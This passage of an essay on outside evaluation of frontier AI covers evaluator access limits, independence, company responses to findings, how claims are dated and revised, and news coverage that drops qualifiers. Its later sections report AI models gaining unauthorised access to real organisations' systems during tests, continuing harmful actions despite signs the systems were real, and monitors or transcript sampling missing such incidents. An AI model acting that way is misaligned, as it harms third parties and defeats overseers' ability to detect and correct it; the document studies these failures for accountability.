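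Two of OpenAI's restrictions could affect the conclusions directly. Under one of them, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and faulty memory, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal.

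Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Embedded assessment is meant to cover internal use, so this restriction leaves a serious gap in what the public can learn. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI declined. It plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

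NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

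OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

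The critics are right that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. But limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. Transluce can find out whether a test misses deception by examining the test and its transcripts, without reading anyone's messages, though it could not learn that way whether managers ignored a warning.

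### Shared staff, funders and outlook

Evaluators may also be too close to the companies or to one another. The same few organisations do much of this work. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. An evaluator who might soon work for a company, or sell to it, has a reason not to annoy it. People move between these organisations, as the job offer during the Anthropic assessment shows. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

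These ties could bias results in opposite directions. Dependence on a developer would probably make an evaluator more lenient, while sharing funders or colleagues who consider AI extremely dangerous could make evaluators quicker to see danger. In both cases, agreement between two evaluators would be weaker evidence than it looks, because both could have the same bias.

METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in the spring and disagreed with the company about a threshold in the autumn, which counts against the simplest version of the charge that METR is lenient. But a few published disagreements can't show which criticisms an evaluator softened or never made. Agreement between groups with different funders, training and fears is a better check, for example between a safety organisation, a government laboratory and a firm that tests software for banks. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction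 by also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

### Whether companies act on the findings

A good assessment has little effect if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to evaluations. It collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

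Most findings did not require action. The study classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. It found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

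Companies did not necessarily ignore the remaining 86 per cent of these findings. A company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It may have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57 per cent instead of 14. Public records also leave out problems that evaluators reported privately, and companies may respond to those more or less often.

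However, a public announcement does not prove that a fix worked. An evaluator would have to test the new version, partly on cases the developer had not used to train it. The study supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a serious finding. The authors also traced 40 of the 211 adverse findings to some effect on policy, but only one of these involved binding action.

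### Governments, legal duties and older forms of audit

Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators. They do not need a developer's money, and they employ or can consult people with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes giving the American and British institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. But Anthropic takes part voluntarily, so it can refuse a request. A government may also want to play down a risk, for example to help its country's AI industry grow.

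The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Companies that signed it, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The pledge therefore covers anything from a six-week pilot to a team with nearly the same access as an employee.

Some evaluation duties are legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act does not generally require developers to hire outside evaluators. A voluntary code of practice asks them to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. In California, a law that took effect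 in January 2026 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require developers to use them.

Outside evaluation in finance and medicine depends much less on a company's invitation. A listed company usually pays its own auditor, which makes the auditor less financially independent than METR. But the law requires the audit, accounting standards define what the figures mean, and regulators can punish an auditor who approves false accounts. Drug companies mostly run and pay for their own trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration can examine the confidential data and refuse to approve the drug, so the public doesn't need to see every record.

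AI evaluation cannot copy all of this yet because it has no equivalent of agreed accounting standards, but some parts do not depend on settled science. Governments could give a public body the right to read unredacted reports, require companies to answer serious findings by a deadline, and have the evaluator test the remedy. The Belfer Center study likewise recommends formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its examiners, Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily.

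## Revising and withdrawing a claim

Readers often see a claim about a model months after the test behind it, by which time the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards. In July 2026, many users decided that Claude Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside testing firm found within a day that the weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model. The next version, Fable 5.1, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking had interfered with unrelated tasks.

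A claim may also need revising because the test has changed. Anthropic updated a virology exam so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but anyone who had ranked the two models by this exam would have had to reverse the ranking.

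Claims that a model cannot do something tend to become outdated fastest. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, and new models may pass tests that older ones failed. In February, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this claim rested mainly on Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

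Sometimes a claim depends on a condition that was never true. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's exchanges with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Testing how well the classifiers worked would not have revealed this, so someone also had to check that they were switched on.

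### Dating a claim

A claim should carry the date of its latest evidence, which may be well before the date of publication. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, covers its models as of 15 July. The claim should also name the events that would reopen it:

- The developer changes the weights, safeguards, tools or harness.
- Someone gets a better result from the same model.
- The test's maker corrects the questions or the scoring.
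- The developer revises another claim that this one relies on.
- Something happens that the claim made unlikely.
- A fixed review date arrives.

In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set conditions for extending its conclusion to later models. It found that Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the scope of that conclusion among the claims Anthropic was arguing for, so outsiders could dispute it along with the rest.

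For a claim that the best models cannot yet do a certain task, the trend in time horizons suggests a latest date for the review:

time until review = doubling time × log₂(length of the task / current horizon)

Suppose a claim concerns a 40-hour task, the best models complete ten-hour tasks half the time, and the length of task they can complete at that rate doubles every four months. They would reach 40 hours in about eight months. If the ability is dangerous, the review should come much sooner, because a model that succeeds one time in ten may already do harm. The trend is also based mostly on software tasks and may not hold for other work.

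### When the benchmark becomes the definition

A list of events that would reopen a claim is useful only if some result could count against the claim. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks can make this impossible. Researchers treat success on a benchmark as evidence of a broad ability such as reasoning, and developers build systems that succeed on it. People gradually come to use "reasoning" to mean whatever those systems do. Kalaitzidis's account differs from Goodhart's law, in which a measure drifts away from a fixed target, because the meaning of "reasoning" shifts to fit the benchmark and no gap appears between them.

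Kalaitzidis applies this to a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for AI that keeps learning from the real world after release. Dupoux and colleagues criticise current systems for learning almost nothing once deployed, but Kalaitzidis objects that they treat open-ended learning in their own tests as a set of fixed tasks with known solutions. A test that counts only how many trials a system needs to reach a set standard can't distinguish a system that continually corrects itself from one that gets the same result some other way.

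As a remedy, Kalaitzidis proposes that evaluators define the ability, identify the theory behind that definition, and work out what a system would need in order to have the ability. They would then check whether a system without the ability could still pass the test. Kalaitzidis says the method would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed this way. The paper gives a worked example but does not compare the two kinds of test.

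The argument is strongest for claims about how a system works, or about broad abilities that nobody measures in any other way. It is weaker for a claim such as "this agent fixes bugs", because people can check the fixes, as METR's reviewers did for SWE-bench Verified.

Companies also use tests to persuade. *Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024) describes Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Google presented the model's "general" capability as a single number, 90 per cent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, against 86.4 per cent for OpenAI's rival model. Grill argues that companies use such figures to attract attention and investment, and that they have a conflict of interest because they also control much of the testing.

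One could reply that a shared benchmark lets rivals settle a dispute that would otherwise be one company's word against another's. Grill's own examples partly support this. Researchers had claimed that new abilities emerge suddenly as models grow, but others reanalysed the results and showed that the choice of metric had made the changes look sudden. But when Microsoft researchers described an OpenAI model as an early form of artificial general intelligence, critics lacked the data to check the claim, so readers could only decide whom to trust.

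A shared benchmark can settle a dispute if both sides accept the tasks and scoring in advance, both can run it, and the claim is only about performance on those tasks. For example, it can establish that one model answers more MMLU questions correctly than another. If the dispute is over which model is more capable in general, the benchmark settles only which model scored higher, and the objections of Grill and Kalaitzidis apply.

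### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

In the summer of 2026, incidents during testing led Anthropic to revise its claim about the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. In February, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low but not negligible". In April, it kept the rating at "very low" for Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than before. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body, and Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. On 24 July, Anthropic cited Fable 5's "very low" rating in its assessment of the new Opus 5.

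Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

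The risk report of 14 August raised the rating to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic explained that the incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". It also reviewed those arguments for the new model, and left unchanged its claims that known misbehaviour would cause little expected harm and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The evidence from its alignment assessment was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less, but the rating stayed at "low".

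Anthropic changed the rating but kept most of its argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating but doubts parts of the reasoning. The argument relies partly on Anthropic being able to notice serious misbehaviour in its records, yet the company found these incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. That seems a good reason to weaken the claim about noticing misbehaviour. If Anthropic had named the claims that the incidents weakened, readers would know what evidence could justify lowering the rating again.

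Anthropic later withdrew part of its first account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It considers them more serious than anything in its earlier system cards, but not a new kind of misbehaviour. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

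### How the qualifiers disappeared

Even the summary in the Fable 5.1 system card omits a qualifier from Anthropic's explanation for the new rating. It mentions the uncertainty but not the belief that the arguments still supported a lower rating. News coverage of the risk report left out more of the explanation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) appeared on the day of the report. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) summarised SiliconANGLE's article three days later. The OECD's database entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), has an AI-generated summary.

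| Text | Version of the news | What was lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Risk went from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents | Anthropic's belief that its arguments still supported the lower rating |
| SiliconANGLE | The rating concerns "smaller hazards", and the disclosure came in June | The rating concerns catastrophic harm, and the disclosure came in July |
| SC Media | The same two errors, with "internal system tampering" in the headline | The subject of the rating, now also missing from the headline |
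| OECD | Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of the risks | Anthropic's statement to Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release |

The omission in Axios matters because more evidence could resolve greater uncertainty about a danger, while a greater danger would need stronger safeguards. The later errors are easier to catch because SiliconANGLE's own link leads to an article dated 31 July.

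News coverage of Anthropic's February report also dropped qualifiers. The report stated that in some tests of computer use, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted "in small ways" in the article but not in the headline. The headlines of NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* and SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) also omitted the phrase. Axios shortened the overall rating from "very low" to "low", so a reader who remembered its version would not have noticed that the rating changed in August.

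Latour and Woolgar observed that scientists dropped the qualifiers from a statement as they came to accept it. In this case, the qualifiers were dropped within days, before anyone outside Anthropic had checked the claim. A reader who wants to rely on such a claim should find the original sentence and check its subject, its date and the reason given for it.

### Evidence from real use

The summer's incidents began as tests but had real consequences, and they exposed a fault that Anthropic's pre-release audits had missed. Anthropic had never tested behavior in a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Records of real events can reveal situations that no test designer thought of, and one well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens.

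Records of real use are much weaker evidence of how often a behaviour occurs than of whether it can occur. The three incidents reported in July involved six of about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. When Anthropic rebuilt a similar situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Both figures can be right because most of the 141,000 runs probably gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack a real system. A rate from real use is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the cases it counts.

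Sampling transcripts can also miss rare events. The incidents Anthropic has found involved seven runs in total. A random 1 per cent sample of the transcripts would have a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.99⁷), and a 10 per cent sample would have a 52 per cent chance. The reviewer must also recognise the problem. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

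Searching every transcript is better, but the search can have gaps. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents served as a positive control, but all four came from tests built by the same partner, so they show little about whether the search would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

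Incident reports from users have further gaps, because people report only what they notice and choose to disclose. The reports also rarely show what would have happened without the AI system. A field study can show this, for example by giving a coding agent to randomly chosen teams and comparing their security faults with those of other teams. Such a study takes months, and the developer may replace the model before it ends. Other changes at the company can also affect the result, as may have happened in the British trial of hospital budgets.

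After an incident, a developer should fix the immediate fault and re-examine the claim. It can rebuild the situation as a test, vary the details to look for the cause, and run the test on other models. In Anthropic's rebuilt test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But the newer models took these actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems. It has added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks, and expects that the checks still have other gaps.
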